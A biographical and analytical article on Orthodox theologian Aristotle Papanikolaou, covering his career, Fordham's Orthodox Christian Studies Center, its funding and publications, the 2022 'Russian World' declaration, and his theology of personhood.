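# Aristotle Papanikolaou: Orthodox theologian and co-founder of Fordham's Orthodox Christian Studies Center

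## Who is Aristotle Papanikolaou, and what posts has he held?

Aristotle Papanikolaou is an American theologian of the Eastern Orthodox Church and a professor at Fordham University, a Jesuit university in New York. He holds Fordham's Archbishop Demetrios Chair in Orthodox Theology and Culture, and in 2012 he and the church historian George Demacopoulos founded the university's Orthodox Christian Studies Center. Apart from the Center, he is best known for two books. *Being with God* (2006) examines the Trinity and how human beings can share the life of a God they cannot comprehend. *The Mystical as Political* (2012) defends liberal democracy on Orthodox grounds. He is a Chicago native, and colleagues call him Telly.

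Eastern Orthodoxy is a family of self-governing Christian churches, including the Greek and Russian churches, that share the Byzantine tradition and do not accept the pope's authority. It has long been the main form of Christianity in Russia, the Balkans and much of Eastern Europe. The Ecumenical Patriarchate, the see of Constantinople (now Istanbul), ranks first in honour among these churches but does not govern the others. Patriarch Bartholomew heads the Patriarchate, which includes the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, where Papanikolaou has worked and taught.

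Theosis, or deification, is the Orthodox teaching that God made human beings to share in God's own life while remaining creatures. Papanikolaou usually calls this union "divine-human communion", and the idea is still central to his work. According to his Fordham University faculty profile, *Aristotle Papanikolaou*, he is currently researching how theosis affects our understanding of what it means to be human, including topics such as sin, virtue and identity.

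### Education

Papanikolaou earned his BA at Fordham in 1988, summa cum laude, with a major in theology and a minor in classical Greek. The university gave him its Jouin Award that year for the best student record in theology. In the Orthodox Christian Studies Center's tenth-anniversary booklet, he named two mentors from his student years, John Meyendorff and Stella Moundas. Meyendorff, a priest and historian, taught Byzantine history at Fordham from 1967 to 1992 and, from 1984, was also dean of St Vladimir's, an Orthodox seminary in Yonkers. Moundas directed the office of Fordham's president for more than four decades. She opened her home to the Orthodox students and put the university's leaders in touch with the Greek community.

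Papanikolaou told Fordham University in 2015 that he had taken one of Meyendorff's courses and that Meyendorff had advised his honours thesis. That year Solon and Marianna Patterson endowed a second Fordham chair in Orthodox studies, and Papanikolaou suggested naming it after Meyendorff. Demacopoulos now holds that chair. According to St. Vladimir's Seminary's *Protopresbyter John Meyendorff Honored in Centennial Celebration* (2026), Papanikolaou spoke at a February 2026 tribute for the centenary of Meyendorff's birth. His subject was the distinction between God's essence, which no one can know, and God's energies, the activities in which creatures can share. Meyendorff had made his name with studies of Gregory Palamas, the fourteenth-century monk most closely associated with that doctrine.

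After Fordham, he attended Holy Cross Greek Orthodox School of Theology in Brookline, Massachusetts, where he graduated first in his class with a Master of Divinity in 1991. One of his teachers there was the biblical scholar Demetrios Trakatellis, later Archbishop of America. More than twenty years later, the archbishop recalled that Papanikolaou had been "ruthless in asking questions" and had made a lot of work for him.

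Papanikolaou received his doctorate from the University of Chicago in March 1998. His curriculum vitae names two "co-mentors", Bernard McGinn, a historian of Christian mysticism, and David Tracy, a Catholic theologian. His dissertation compared two of the most influential Orthodox thinkers of the twentieth century, Vladimir Lossky, a Russian émigré who worked in Paris, and John Zizioulas, a Greek theologian and bishop. It dealt with apophaticism, the view that God exceeds every concept, so theology must also say what God is not, and with ontology, the theory of what it is to be. He published an article on the two men in *Modern Theology* in 2003, and *Being with God* grew from the same comparison. Only one of his three degrees, the one from Holy Cross, is from an Orthodox school.

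### From Holy Cross to Fordham

Papanikolaou returned to Holy Cross before finishing his doctorate, as a doctoral fellow in residence for 1995–96. He was assistant to the school's president in 1996–97 and registrar from 1997 to 1999, and taught as an adjunct instructor throughout those three years. In 1999 he became assistant professor of theology and ethics, a post he held for one year. The Orthodox Christian Studies Center dates his service at the school from 1995 to 2000, which includes the fellowship.

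Fordham hired him as an assistant professor in September 2000. He became an associate professor with tenure in September 2006, the year his first book came out, and a full professor in September 2012, the year of his second. He was also the theology department's associate chair for undergraduate studies at Fordham's Lincoln Center campus in Manhattan from 2004 to 2007 and again from 2008 to 2011. In 2007, he and Demacopoulos started the Orthodox studies programme that became the Center.

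Four Fordham faculty fellowships supported his research between 2003 and 2017. He also won a sabbatical grant from the Louisville Institute for 2012–13, which he used to begin studying what Eastern Christian ideas of virtue could offer combat veterans living with trauma. He drew partly on the French philosopher Michel Foucault's account of truth-telling. He later published chapters on war and virtue and on "moral injury", the damage people suffer from what they have done or seen done in war.

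His outside appointments have also been mostly in ethics, though he trained in the doctrine of God. Since 2019 he has been on the editorial boards of *New Blackfriars*, *Studies in Christian Ethics* and a T&T Clark book series in theological ethics, and from 2022 to 2025 he was on the board of the *Journal of the Society of Christian Ethics*. For a year from October 2021 he also belonged to a World Council of Churches group on racism and xenophobia.

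### The Archbishop Demetrios Chair

In February 2009, more than four years before Papanikolaou was appointed to the chair, Fordham University announced a $2 million gift from the Jaharis Family Foundation to fund it. The announcement came at Fordham's annual Orthodoxy in America lecture, a series that Michael Jaharis, founder of the drug company Kos Pharmaceuticals, and his wife Mary had helped to start in 2004. The chair is named after Archbishop Demetrios, Papanikolaou's former teacher, who by then headed the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America.

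Papanikolaou says he took up the chair in September 2013. The archbishop and Fordham's president, Joseph McShane, formally installed him on 18 November at the university's Bronx campus. Fordham described the holder's task as studying the historical relationship between Orthodox Christianity and Hellenism, but Papanikolaou used his inaugural lecture, "Violence and Virtue", to present his work on war. Maria Pappas, covering the event for a student newspaper, reported his view that learning to love is a struggle that bears on war, and that violence does not make love impossible.

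Fordham called the chair a "first", but the scope of the claim varied. In 2009 Papanikolaou said the gift established the first university-endowed chair devoted specifically to Orthodox Christianity, with no geographical limit. Before the installation, Fordham repeated his wording but limited the claim to the United States. Demacopoulos called it the first chair in Orthodox theology at any university in the country. After the ceremony, Fordham described it as a first for Orthodox studies in the Western Hemisphere.

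The American version is the safest of these, but even it depends heavily on the word "university", because Orthodox seminaries already had named professorships. Stanley Harakas, who gave the lecture on the evening of the 2009 announcement, was Archbishop Iakovos Professor of Orthodox Theology Emeritus at Holy Cross.

In autumn 2011, between Fordham's gift and its installation, the University of Notre Dame established a chair in Byzantine theology, also named after Archbishop Demetrios. The Observer's *New chair endowed in Byzantine Theology* (2011) gives its field as the theology of the medieval Greek-speaking Church. Fordham's gift came first, and its chair covers a wider field. Fordham is the only source on whether any other American university had established such a chair earlier.

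### Honours and the Emory fellowship

On 31 October 2010, at the Greek Orthodox cathedral in Manhattan, a representative of Patriarch Bartholomew made Papanikolaou and Demacopoulos Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate, an honour for laymen who have served the Church with distinction. Razis (2010) explained in *Fordham Theology Professors Honored by Ecumenical Patriarch* that the title now brings membership of the Order of Saint Andrew the Apostle, founded in 1966. New members swear to defend and promote the Orthodox faith and to concern themselves with the inalienable rights of humanity. Much of the order's work is lobbying for religious freedom, above all for the Patriarchate and the small Greek Orthodox community that remains in Turkey.

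Each archon also receives an individual title, and Papanikolaou's is *Prostatis ton Grammaton*, "Defender of Letters". According to the Archons of the Ecumenical Patriarchate's *Aristotle Papanikolaou, Ph.D*, he is also one of the order's regional commanders, and in 2009 he coordinated Fordham's award of an honorary doctorate to Bartholomew. Demacopoulos saw the archon title as recognition of the Fordham programme, which seems at least partly right, since the Patriarchate honoured both of the programme's directors on the same day. The title also ties Papanikolaou publicly to Constantinople, which is relevant to his writing on disputes between Orthodox churches.

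Fordham gave him its Award for Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching in the Humanities in 2012. He still chooses to teach the first-year introduction to theology every year, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Aristotle Papanikolaou, 2024 Alum of the Year*. The trustees of the Baptist Theological Union chose him as Alum of the Year on the recommendation of the school's Alumni Council. The school praised his scholarship for its position between Western theology and the Orthodox traditions, and its dean, James Robinson, particularly praised his work in building the Center. Papanikolaou was scheduled to speak on "incarnational pluralism" in church and politics on 24 May 2024. Both Chicago and Papanikolaou date his PhD to 1998, so the 1997 date in the Archons' biography is probably a mistake.

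His connection with Emory University in Atlanta is older than most of these honours and harder to date exactly. His curriculum vitae lists him as a senior fellow of Emory's Center for the Study of Law and Religion continuously since 15 April 2005. The Center's *Aristotle Papanikolaou* refers in the past tense to a senior fellowship on a particular project, Christian Jurisprudence II. Fordham called him a senior fellow at Emory in 2013, but he was not on the general list of senior fellows that the Center had online in March 2026, which is for outside scholars who have contributed to its work in the previous two years. The only source for an unbroken fellowship since 2005 is his own curriculum vitae.

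He now holds a McDonald Distinguished Senior Fellowship at Emory. The Center for the Study of Law and Religion's *McDonald Agape Foundation Awards $2 Million to CSLR* (2023) describes a plan for about fifteen scholars of law and religion, from Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox backgrounds, to meet regularly in the United States and Europe from 2024 to 2029 and produce a connected series of books and articles. The group Emory appointed in 2024 has 19 members, according to the University of Bonn, where another fellow teaches. The fellows keep their posts at their own universities.

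### Present titles

As of June 2026, Fordham lists Papanikolaou as Professor of Theology, holder of the Archbishop Demetrios Chair and "Co-founding Director" of the Orthodox Christian Studies Center. He also uses "Co-founding Director" in his curriculum vitae, but "Co-Director" is in use for the same job. The Center's printed programme for a lecture on 29 October 2025 listed him and his colleague George E. Demacopoulos as co-directors, and Demacopoulos's Fordham faculty profile still used "Co-Director" in June 2026.

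Papanikolaou and Demacopoulos signed the Orthodox Christian Studies Center's tenth-anniversary booklet, from about 2022, as co-directors. Fordham had used a now outdated title for Papanikolaou, "senior fellow and co-founder", in 2013 and again in 2015, when it wrote that Demacopoulos "now directs" the Center. Papanikolaou says he has been a director since 2012, so either the university's news office was imprecise or Demacopoulos ran the Center alone for some of its early years.

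## What did he and George Demacopoulos build at Fordham?

Demacopoulos, who studies the early and Byzantine Church, joined Papanikolaou on Fordham's theology faculty in 2002. Like Papanikolaou, he had a master's degree from Holy Cross. According to the Orthodox Christian Studies Center, no other theology department in the United States then had two graduates of an Orthodox seminary on its staff.

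They began with one public lecture a year. Archbishop Demetrios gave the first Orthodoxy in America lecture on 4 February 2004. Later speakers included the English bishop and scholar Kallistos Ware, Papanikolaou's doctoral mentor David Tracy and Patriarch Bartholomew. According to Fordham's 2012 application for federal money, the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Enhancing Orthodox Christian Studies at Fordham University*, every lecture had drawn more than 200 people and four more than 400.

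In autumn 2007 Fordham introduced an undergraduate minor in Orthodox Christian studies, the first in the country, with two required courses (Byzantine Christianity and Orthodox ethics) and four electives. The two founders told Kalmoukos (2018), in *Fordham's Orthodox Center Scholars Speak with TNH*, that most of the students are not Orthodox. By 2022 more than 3,000 undergraduates had taken at least one course, but the Orthodox Christian Studies Center's *Orthodox Christian Studies Program* puts the number of minors at just over 100.

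In spring 2012 Fordham turned the programme into the Center, whose main purpose is research. The founders recruited an advisory council to guide and help fund it, and only a third of the council's first members had any tie to Fordham. Accounts of the Center's age differ. The founders have dated their work from the 2004 lecture, while Fordham's news office once gave 2007, the year the minor began.

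### Why a Jesuit university?

Goodwill partly explains why a Jesuit university houses an Orthodox center. The founders told Kalmoukos that Catholics, especially Jesuits, had been good friends to Orthodoxy since the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, even though the Orthodox had not always returned the friendship. Fordham was also already familiar with the subject, thanks to Meyendorff.

In its grant application to the National Endowment for the Humanities, Fordham made the more ambitious argument that only a university free of church and political censorship could bring the study of Orthodoxy together. It said that Orthodox seminaries study Orthodoxy from inside the faith, usually to serve the needs of the community, and that church and state limit what academics can say in Russia and Eastern Europe. Western universities are freer, it said, but their specialists work in separate departments,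 such as art history, Slavic studies and theology, and seldom read one another's work.

That argument supports basing the Center at a university, though not specifically a Jesuit one. It also makes the Center sound more detached than it is. The founders told Kalmoukos that it was both a place of learning and a witness to the Orthodox faith. They are faculty advisers to the Orthodox student fellowship, which holds services on campus, and in 2022 Papanikolaou called the Center a "worshiping community". A Catholic university can probably accommodate this mix of learning and worship more easily than a state university could.

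### Who paid for it

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, awarded the Center a $500,000 "challenge grant", conditional on the Center raising $1.5 million itself. Papanikolaou's curriculum vitae lists the grant at $2,000,000, which is the sum of the two. According to Fordham University, the federal money was to come in four yearly instalments, each conditional on $375,000 in donations. It was Fordham's first challenge grant from the agency, and the university called it the first federal grant specifically for Orthodox Christian studies.

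The Center met its target before the August 2017 deadline. Fordham University counted 533 donors, whose gifts and pledges ranged from $2.50 to $150,000. People with no earlier connection to Fordham gave 39 percent of the money.

Fordham planned to spend 4 percent of the endowment a year, or about $80,000, almost all of it on fellowships for established scholars and for doctoral students finishing a dissertation. The first fellow, in 2017, was Aram Sarkisian, a doctoral student at Northwestern University who was writing about Russian Orthodox Christians in America during the first Red Scare. The balance between faculty and doctoral fellows has varied since. In 2020–21, for instance, the Center had two faculty fellows under this scheme and no doctoral fellow.

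Other donors support fellowships in traditions outside Eastern Orthodoxy. An anonymous donor has paid for research on Coptic Christianity since 2017. In 2021, the Center and the Armenian Church's Eastern Diocese in America began a fellowship in Armenian Christian studies, whose holder also runs the diocese's Zohrab Information Center. The Coptic and Armenian churches broke with the Byzantine church after the Council of Chalcedon in 451, so the Center's use of "Orthodox" includes churches outside the family to which its founders belong. By its own count, the Center has now awarded 27 fellowships.

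The Jaharis and Patterson gifts separately funded Fordham's two endowed chairs. Demacopoulos's chair supports work on relations between the Orthodox and Catholic churches, and the Pattersons had earlier pledged $500,000 for a conference held every three years. In 2012 the founders hoped to raise $10 million for the Center within five to seven years. Ten years later they were campaigning for another $5 million.

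### The human rights project

The Center's other large grant paid for a project on Orthodoxy and human rights. Papanikolaou lists it at $610,000 for 2018 to 2022 and names himself as a co-principal investigator. The Henry Luce Foundation gave $360,000, and Leadership 100, a Greek Orthodox donors' organisation, promised $250,000 over four years.

The project brought together 25 scholars and five journalists. They first met at Fordham's law school in March 2019, according to Leadership 100's *Orthodox Christian Studies Center of Fordham University Advances Orthodox Christian Theology*. The sociologist Kristina Stoeckl and Michael Hanna of the Century Foundation led sessions on Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and the Yale historian Samuel Moyn led one on human rights in general. The organisers wanted political scientists, historians and theologians to read one another's work, which scholars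 in these fields rarely did. The pandemic forced the Center to postpone the second meeting, planned for March 2020.

The early results were modest. Mariz Tadros published an essay linking domestic violence against Coptic women to human rights, a Fordham doctoral student wrote another on the history of human rights language, and the Greek theologian Pantelis Kalaitzidis had a journal article under contract. Several members later published books in the Center's series, but it is unclear how much of that work the grant supported.

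The project also started from a conclusion, so it was partly advocacy. Its title was "Affirming an Orthodox Christian Theology of Human Rights", and the funders paid for proposals in favour of such a theology as well as for analysis. This does not discredit the research, and Leadership 100 reported that some of the discussion was contentious, but it matters when judging how neutral the Center is.

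### From conferences to books

Most of the books that Papanikolaou and Demacopoulos have edited together began as conferences at Fordham. In June 2007 they held one on Augustine, the fifth-century Latin bishop whom many modern Orthodox writers blame for the errors of Western theology. *Orthodox Readings of Augustine* (2008) examines his place in the Orthodox tradition and whether he could be a bridge between the churches instead of an obstacle. The meeting led the Pattersons to endow the regular conferences, and the Center now counts it as the first.

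In 2010 sixteen scholars came to discuss the idea of the "West". *Orthodox Constructions of the West* (2013) examines how Orthodox Christians came to define themselves against a Western world that they often describe very vaguely. The editors drew on postcolonial studies, which examines how colonial rule affects the way peoples see themselves and others. This was an unusual use of the field, because its scholars had mostly treated Christianity as a tool of the colonisers, whereas Eastern Christians had themselves lived under Crusader and Ottoman rule.

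The next two conferences were about politics and modern society. *Christianity, Democracy, and the Shadow of Constantine*, from the 2013 conference, is named for the first Roman emperor to embrace Christianity. It examines whether churches that grew up in alliance with emperors can accept democracy and religious pluralism. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had suggested that they could not, and Fordham had singled out his "clash of civilizations" thesis for criticism in its grant application. The book won a 2017 award from Alpha Sigma Nu, the Jesuit honour society. *Fundamentalism or Tradition* (2020), from the 2016 conference, is about how believers in a secular age can tell a living tradition from a fundamentalism that only claims to preserve one.

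*Faith, Reason, and Theosis* (2023), from a 2019 conference, returns to doctrine. It examines how faith and reason relate to deification, which Orthodox writers have often presented as something Western Christians lost when they turned to rational argument. The book includes Catholic and Protestant views on the question. The 2022 conference was on the Council of Nicaea, the gathering of bishops in 325 that produced the first version of the Nicene Creed. *Nicaea and the Future of Christianity*, on the same theme, discusses what the council, and the practice of deciding matters in council, can offer divided churches now.

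Most of these books question the habit, which the editors see in their own church, of treating East and West as opposites. This focus is a strength of the series but also limits it, because the editors' choice of subjects already reflects their view that the contrast is exaggerated.

Papanikolaou has also edited collections without Demacopoulos. *Thinking through Faith* (2008), edited with the political scientist Elizabeth Prodromou, is about what Orthodox scholars can contribute by applying their academic training to questions of faith. His chapter is on confession and desire. *Modes of Godly Being* (2013), edited with the ethicist Perry Hamalis, is an issue of the journal *Studies in Christian Ethics*, though his curriculum vitae lists it among his books. It is about what the virtues are if the goal of human life is union with God.

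The two founders also started a book series at Fordham University Press, Orthodox Christianity and Contemporary Thought, which Papanikolaou now edits with Ashley Purpura, a former Fordham doctoral student. Demacopoulos and Vera Shevzov, of Smith College, have edited the *Journal of Orthodox Christian Studies* since it began in 2018. Johns Hopkins University Press publishes the journal twice a year.

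### Public Orthodoxy

The Center reaches most of its readers through Public Orthodoxy, a free website that has published short essays for a general audience since autumn 2015. The historian Martin Marty welcomed the site in a column for the University of Chicago Divinity School, also titled *Public Orthodoxy*. He cited essays by Demacopoulos and Papanikolaou posted on 25 September and 12 October 2015, which confirms the date. Both essays had been talks at a Fordham conference that June.

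According to the Orthodox Christian Studies Center's *Public Orthodoxy*, its editors do not accept essays that challenge the dogmatic claims of Church councils, but they otherwise promise academic freedom. They warn readers not to mistake an essay for the Center's own position or for a statement by bishops. Most writers are academics, but priests, bishops and laypeople outside academia also contribute. The founders told Kalmoukos that they meant the site for subjects many Orthodox would rather not discuss, such as ordaining women as deacons.

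An undated page from the Center lists five languages and more than one million readers. By 2022 the site had seven languages (English, Bulgarian, Georgian, Greek, Romanian, Russian and Serbian) and more than two million readers, and the Center now claims over 2.5 million. These are running totals since 2015, so they do not show monthly readership. The readership is heavily American. In 2022, 1.2 million views came from the United States, 99,000 from Greece and 35,000 from Russia.

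Papanikolaou's list of publications includes two of the five most-read pieces in 2022, one about being a Christian under President Trump and one about racism. The most-read piece was a different kind of text.

### The "Russian World" declaration

On 13 March 2022, 17 days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Center and the Volos Academy for Theological Studies in Greece published a declaration against the teaching known as *Russkii mir*, or "Russian world". According to this teaching, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus form a single civilisation with one language, one church and one patriarch, who works in harmony with one national leader. President Putin and Patriarch Kirill of Moscow had appealed to it for years.

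The drafters called the teaching a heresy, relying mainly on a council held in Constantinople in 1872 that condemned organising the Church by ethnic group. They modelled their text partly on the Barmen Declaration of 1934, in which German Protestants rejected Nazi control of the church. After each of six passages from the Gospels and Paul, the drafters state something they affirm and something they reject. They reject the worship of any state, the demonising of the West and prayers for peace by people who do nothing to bring it about, among other things. They applied the same standard to claims of a sacred Greek, Romanian or Ukrainian identity.

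In *A Declaration on the "Russian World" (Russkii Mir) Teaching*, Gallaher and Kalaitzidis (2022) list Papanikolaou and Demacopoulos among nine "organizers and facilitators", whose part they call as essential as that of the seven main drafters. They name the drafters as John Chryssavgis, Cyril Hovorun, Paul Ladouceur, Richard René, Georgios Vlantis (who had the idea) and themselves. Gallaher and Kalaitzidis, who coordinated the drafting, had both belonged to the Center's human rights project, so the network it built was probably useful here.

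Demacopoulos was the declaration's eighteenth signatory. Papanikolaou was not among the first thousand, and he may have signed later or not at all. His absence is weak evidence that he disagreed with the declaration, since he helped to organise it and the Center he directs published it.

The declaration had more than 1,000 signatures by 22 March, according to the University of Exeter's *Hundreds of experts sign declaration denouncing religious ideology driving Vladimir Putin's invasion*, and by late April it had been translated into 19 languages. At an Oxford conference on 4 April, 83 theologians and political scientists, including Jürgen Moltmann and Tomáš Halík, signed a statement supporting it, according to The Tablet's *Theologians condemn Christian nationalism and Russian world*.

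OrthoChristian, a website run by Sretensky Monastery in Moscow, criticized the declaration. Its article *Declaration on the Teaching of "Russian World" as a Document* objected that the text starts as geopolitics and only then turns to theology, and that the great majority of signatories shared their governments' political position. The declaration does open with the invasion and the conduct of Russia's leaders, but its drafters were attacking a doctrine about church and state and could hardly have left politics out. Agreeing with a government also doesn't make a theological argument wrong, and some people signed from inside Russia.

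A more difficult problem is authority, because in Orthodoxy condemning a heresy is normally the role of bishops in council, not of scholars with an online petition. The drafters could answer that they were applying the 1872 ruling, not making a new one, but it is still their own judgement that the ruling covers the "Russian world".

The founders do not seem to have answered OrthoChristian directly. Their closest thing to a reply came earlier, in 2018, when Kalmoukos asked them about the Church's attitude to theology. They said that some people, even bishops, wrongly dismissed theologians as speculators, and that part of a theologian's job was to criticise what the institutional Church does. They gave the Russian Orthodox Church as an example.

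### The Center in 2026

For its first ten years the Center had no space of its own, and its directors worked on different campuses, Papanikolaou in Manhattan and Demacopoulos in the Bronx. In September 2022 Fordham announced a permanent home for it in the basement of Loyola Hall on the Rose Hill campus in the Bronx. The Serbian Orthodox Diocese of Eastern America's *A Home for Orthodox Christian Studies at Fordham University* describes a planned 1,500-square-foot space with offices, a conference room, a common area for students and a small chapel with new icons. Demacopoulos expected construction could begin in late 2023. It is unclear whether the Center has moved in.

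The Center hosted its first conference on Coptic Christianity in May 2025, and Fordham University reported another visit by Patriarch Bartholomew that September. Russia is still a major concern for the Center. In July 2026 Public Orthodoxy's *News* announced a book by one of the site's editors, Sergei Chapnin, who once ran the Moscow Patriarchate's publishing house. The book documents religious persecution in Russia since 2022, including the cases of priests the Church defrocked and believers the state imprisoned for refusing to bless the war.

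## What does he mean by a person, and what has he said about AI?

For Papanikolaou, to be a person is to be unique and free, and human beings become so only in relationships of love, above all with God. In everyday English, by contrast, any human being is a person, and philosophers often use the word for a being that can reason or is aware of itself. Papanikolaou took his idea from modern Orthodox writing on the Trinity, the doctrine that one God exists as three persons, Father, Son and Holy Spirit. He has since applied it to abuse, war, dementia and, briefly, artificial intelligence.

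The idea grew out of his comparison of Vladimir Lossky and John Zizioulas in *Divine Energies or Divine Personhood* (2003) and *Being with God* (2006).

### Lossky and Zizioulas

Both theologians start from the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus Christ. If Christ united God and humanity, other people can share God's life too, and theologians have to explain how a creature can do so without becoming God. Both reject the idea that people share God's essence, because that would erase the difference between creator and creature. As Papanikolaou shows in *Being with God*, both also use divine-human communion to set Orthodoxy apart from "Western" theologies.

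Lossky and Zizioulas also share a vocabulary, which comes from the Cappadocian Fathers, fourth-century Greek theologians who included Basil of Caesarea, Gregory of Nazianzus and Gregory of Nyssa. The Cappadocians used *ousia*, or essence, for what the Father, Son and Spirit have in common, and *hypostasis* for what is unique to each. Modern Orthodox theologians usually translate *hypostasis* as "person". Lossky and Zizioulas disagree about how much anyone can learn about God from these words.

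Lossky began by arguing that human beings form their concepts from created things, so no concept can reach God's essence, which is unlike anything created. But he held that God's energies are fully God, and that people grow towards theosis by sharing in them more and more. He ruled out sharing in Christ's hypostasis, because it belongs to Christ alone.

If God's energies are eternal and fully divine, and the world shares in them, it seems to follow that the world itself is divine, or at least that God had to create it. Lossky thought that theologians should keep such tensions. He called them "antinomies", pairs of opposed statements that are both true, and believed that anyone who resolved them would end up with a God made of concepts. He brought this charge against Thomas Aquinas, the medieval Catholic theologian, and against the *filioque*, the Western addition to the Nicene Creed by which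 the Spirit proceeds from the Son as well as the Father. In Lossky's view, the *filioque* makes the persons of the Trinity depend on an impersonal essence.

Zizioulas begins with worship, believing that in the Eucharist, the service of bread and wine, the Holy Spirit makes the congregation the body of the risen Christ, so that worshippers meet God's own inner life. He then separates the claim that God exists from claims about what God is and how God exists. God's essence, or what God is, remains unknowable, and theology "has nothing to say" about it. But God exists as three persons in communion, and because worshippers experience this, they can know something of it, though never everything.

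He credits the Cappadocians with a revolution in the idea of being. Greek already had the word *prosopon* for a role on stage or in society, which implied relationships but not real existence. The Cappadocians identified it with *hypostasis*, a word for something that really exists, so they could say that relationships are part of what a being is. They also taught the "monarchy of the Father", meaning that the Father, not a shared essence, is the cause of the Son and the Spirit. Zizioulas concludes that God's own existence depends on the free love of a person.

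This matters to Zizioulas because created things die by nature. Salvation must therefore include freedom from nature, and God could not give a freedom that God did not have. Zizioulas believes that baptism gives human beings the Son's own relationship with the Father. God's energies have a much smaller place in his theology than in Lossky's.

### Why he sides with Zizioulas

Lossky and Zizioulas both believe in divine-human communion, and Papanikolaou judges them by whose theology makes better sense of it. He chooses Zizioulas, mainly because he thinks Lossky contradicts himself. In his later work, Lossky described the persons of the Trinity as free, loving and able to go beyond themselves, which is an account of how God exists. But his apophaticism allows theologians to say only that God is a Trinity, not how, so he has no grounds for his account of divine persons or for the lessons he draws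 from it about human ones.

Papanikolaou also argues that Lossky is open to his own criticism of Western theologians, whom he accused of putting God's essence ahead of the three persons. By insisting that God's inner life is unknowable, Lossky kept an essence, though an unknowable one, at the centre of his own doctrine. Papanikolaou also doubts that sharing in God's energies means sharing in the life of the Trinity. Lossky compared deified human beings with Christ, who has a human and a divine nature. But deified human beings have divine energies, not a divine nature, and unlike the person of Christ, they grow.

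Zizioulas avoids these problems. He can say how Christians know the Trinity, through the Eucharist, and why it matters for salvation. Papanikolaou still thinks Zizioulas treated Lossky unfairly. Zizioulas accused Lossky of a "mystical trinitarianism" in which the three persons lose their distinctness. He relied heavily on a book from 1944, before Lossky had worked out his ideas about persons. Lossky had also written that negative theology never goes so far as to deny the persons. Papanikolaou therefore presents Zizioulas as completing Lossky's work. The *Anglican Theological Review*'s review of Papanikolaou's *Being with God* describes him as finding the two theologies "dissimilar, even mutually incompatible". That is true of their views on how people know God, but much less so of their views on personhood.

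A follower of Lossky could reply that Lossky wanted theology to hold opposites together, so the difficulty of reconciling essence and energies is not a strong objection. But Papanikolaou seems right to criticize Lossky for making claims about divine persons that his own method can't support. Zizioulas's solution also has a weakness, because it depends on the claim that worshippers experience God's inner life, which Lossky would have denied. Papanikolaou makes a good case that Zizioulas is more coherent than Lossky, but this doesn't establish that Zizioulas is right about God.

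### What makes someone a person

Papanikolaou defines a person most clearly in a 2017 Sydney lecture, published as *From Sophia to Personhood* (2018). Following Zizioulas, he says that a person is "hypostatic", meaning irreplaceably unique, and "ekstatic", meaning free. *Ekstasis* literally means standing outside oneself, and in this theology it means going out of oneself towards another. By freedom he means release from necessity, including death and the damage people suffer from their own or others' sin, rather than a wide choice of options. Nobody can achieve this freedom alone, and no ability, such as reason or self-awareness, is enough to make someone a person.

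One of his examples is a patient with Alzheimer's disease who may forget her own name. Her family still relate to her as Helen or Maria, and so they affirm a uniqueness that she can no longer express. By contrast, he gives Nazi concentration camps and Soviet gulags as examples of relationships that "depersonalize" human beings. A prisoner can insist on being unique and free, but the oppressor ignores this claim. Papanikolaou says that the claim's only basis is God's eternal relationship with each human being. Secular defenders of human rights would dispute this, and in the lecture he asserts it more than he argues for it.

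*Kenosis*, or self-emptying, is the most controversial part of the idea. The term comes from Paul's Letter to the Philippians, which says Christ "emptied himself" to become human. Advice to empty oneself can harm people who already have too little power, and Papanikolaou (2003) took up that problem in *Person, Kenosis and Abuse*. He discussed an exchange between two British theologians, Daphne Hampson, who doubts that kenosis helps women, and Sarah Coakley, who defends a form of it. He also discussed the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar. Papanikolaou had titled a 1999 lecture at Fordham "Person as Kenosis", which suggests that he sees self-emptying as part of being a person, not merely as something a person might choose to do.

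In the Sydney lecture, he also criticised Zizioulas for writing as if personhood simply happens in the Eucharist. Papanikolaou thinks people have to learn to love. He draws on Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century monk who taught that the virtues help people to love, and on Dumitru Stăniloae, a twentieth-century Romanian theologian who described love as a dialogue. His work on war gave him more evidence, because trauma can leave people afraid of public places, unable to sleep and quick to anger, which makes love harder. He thinks practices such as telling the truth about what happened can help. This makes the theory more complicated but more believable, since people can go to church for years without becoming more loving.

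### Turcescu's objection

In 2002 the theologian Lucian Turcescu argued in *Modern Theology* that Zizioulas owed more to modern personalism and existentialism than to the Cappadocians. Personalism treats persons as the most basic reality or value, and existentialism is concerned with human freedom in the face of death. Zizioulas contrasts a person, whom relationships make unique, with an individual, who is just one more example of human nature. Turcescu took his evidence from Gregory of Nyssa and called the contrast a modern misreading of him. The objection is serious because Zizioulas claims the authority of the Fathers for his view.

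In *Is John Zizioulas an Existentialist in Disguise?*, Papanikolaou (2004) made two main replies to Turcescu. He argued that evidence from Gregory of Nyssa cannot show that the other Cappadocians had no relational idea of the person. He also argued that Turcescu had ignored the monarchy of the Father, which Papanikolaou considers central to Zizioulas's case.

Both replies are fair, but they show only that Turcescu had not proved his point, not that the Cappadocians agreed with Zizioulas. A theologian can believe that the Father is the cause of the Son and the Spirit without believing that to be a person is to be free from nature.

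Papanikolaou later conceded much of the historical argument, agreeing in the Sydney lecture that theologies of personhood like those of Lossky and Zizioulas "are not exactly to be found in the fathers". He traced the link between person and freedom, and between nature and necessity, to Sergius Bulgakov, a Russian theologian who had studied German Idealist philosophers such as Fichte. Lossky attacked Bulgakov but adopted his main categories and presented them as the teaching of the Fathers. So modern philosophy did shape the theory, although Papanikolaou emphasises a different school from the ones Turcescu named.

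He does not think this discredits it. The Fathers themselves took *ousia* and *hypostasis* from Greek philosophy, and he argues that every theologian works with the questions and language of a particular time. The attempt to explain divine-human communion connects modern theologians with the Fathers. In 2003 he had already called Zizioulas's theory consistent with the Fathers' logic, "though not explicit" in their writings. His argument is a better defence than the 2004 reply, but a less ambitious one. Many ideas could be consistent with the Fathers without being theirs, and the lecture gives no clear rule for telling a legitimate development from a distortion.

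*Dialogical Nature, Enousion Person, and Non-ecstatic Will in St Maximus the Confessor*, an essay in the journal *Analogia*, also objects to reading the Fathers through existentialism and personalism, a practice it traces to Lossky. According to Papanikolaou, the dispute over personhood affected preparations for the 2016 council of Orthodox churches in Crete. The Russian delegation demanded that sentences reflecting this theology of personhood be rewritten, before the Russian church decided not to attend. Papanikolaou remains involved in the scholarly debate as an editorial board member of *OmegAlpha* (2026), a journal on Zizioulas's theology.

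### Artificial intelligence in 1998 and 2025

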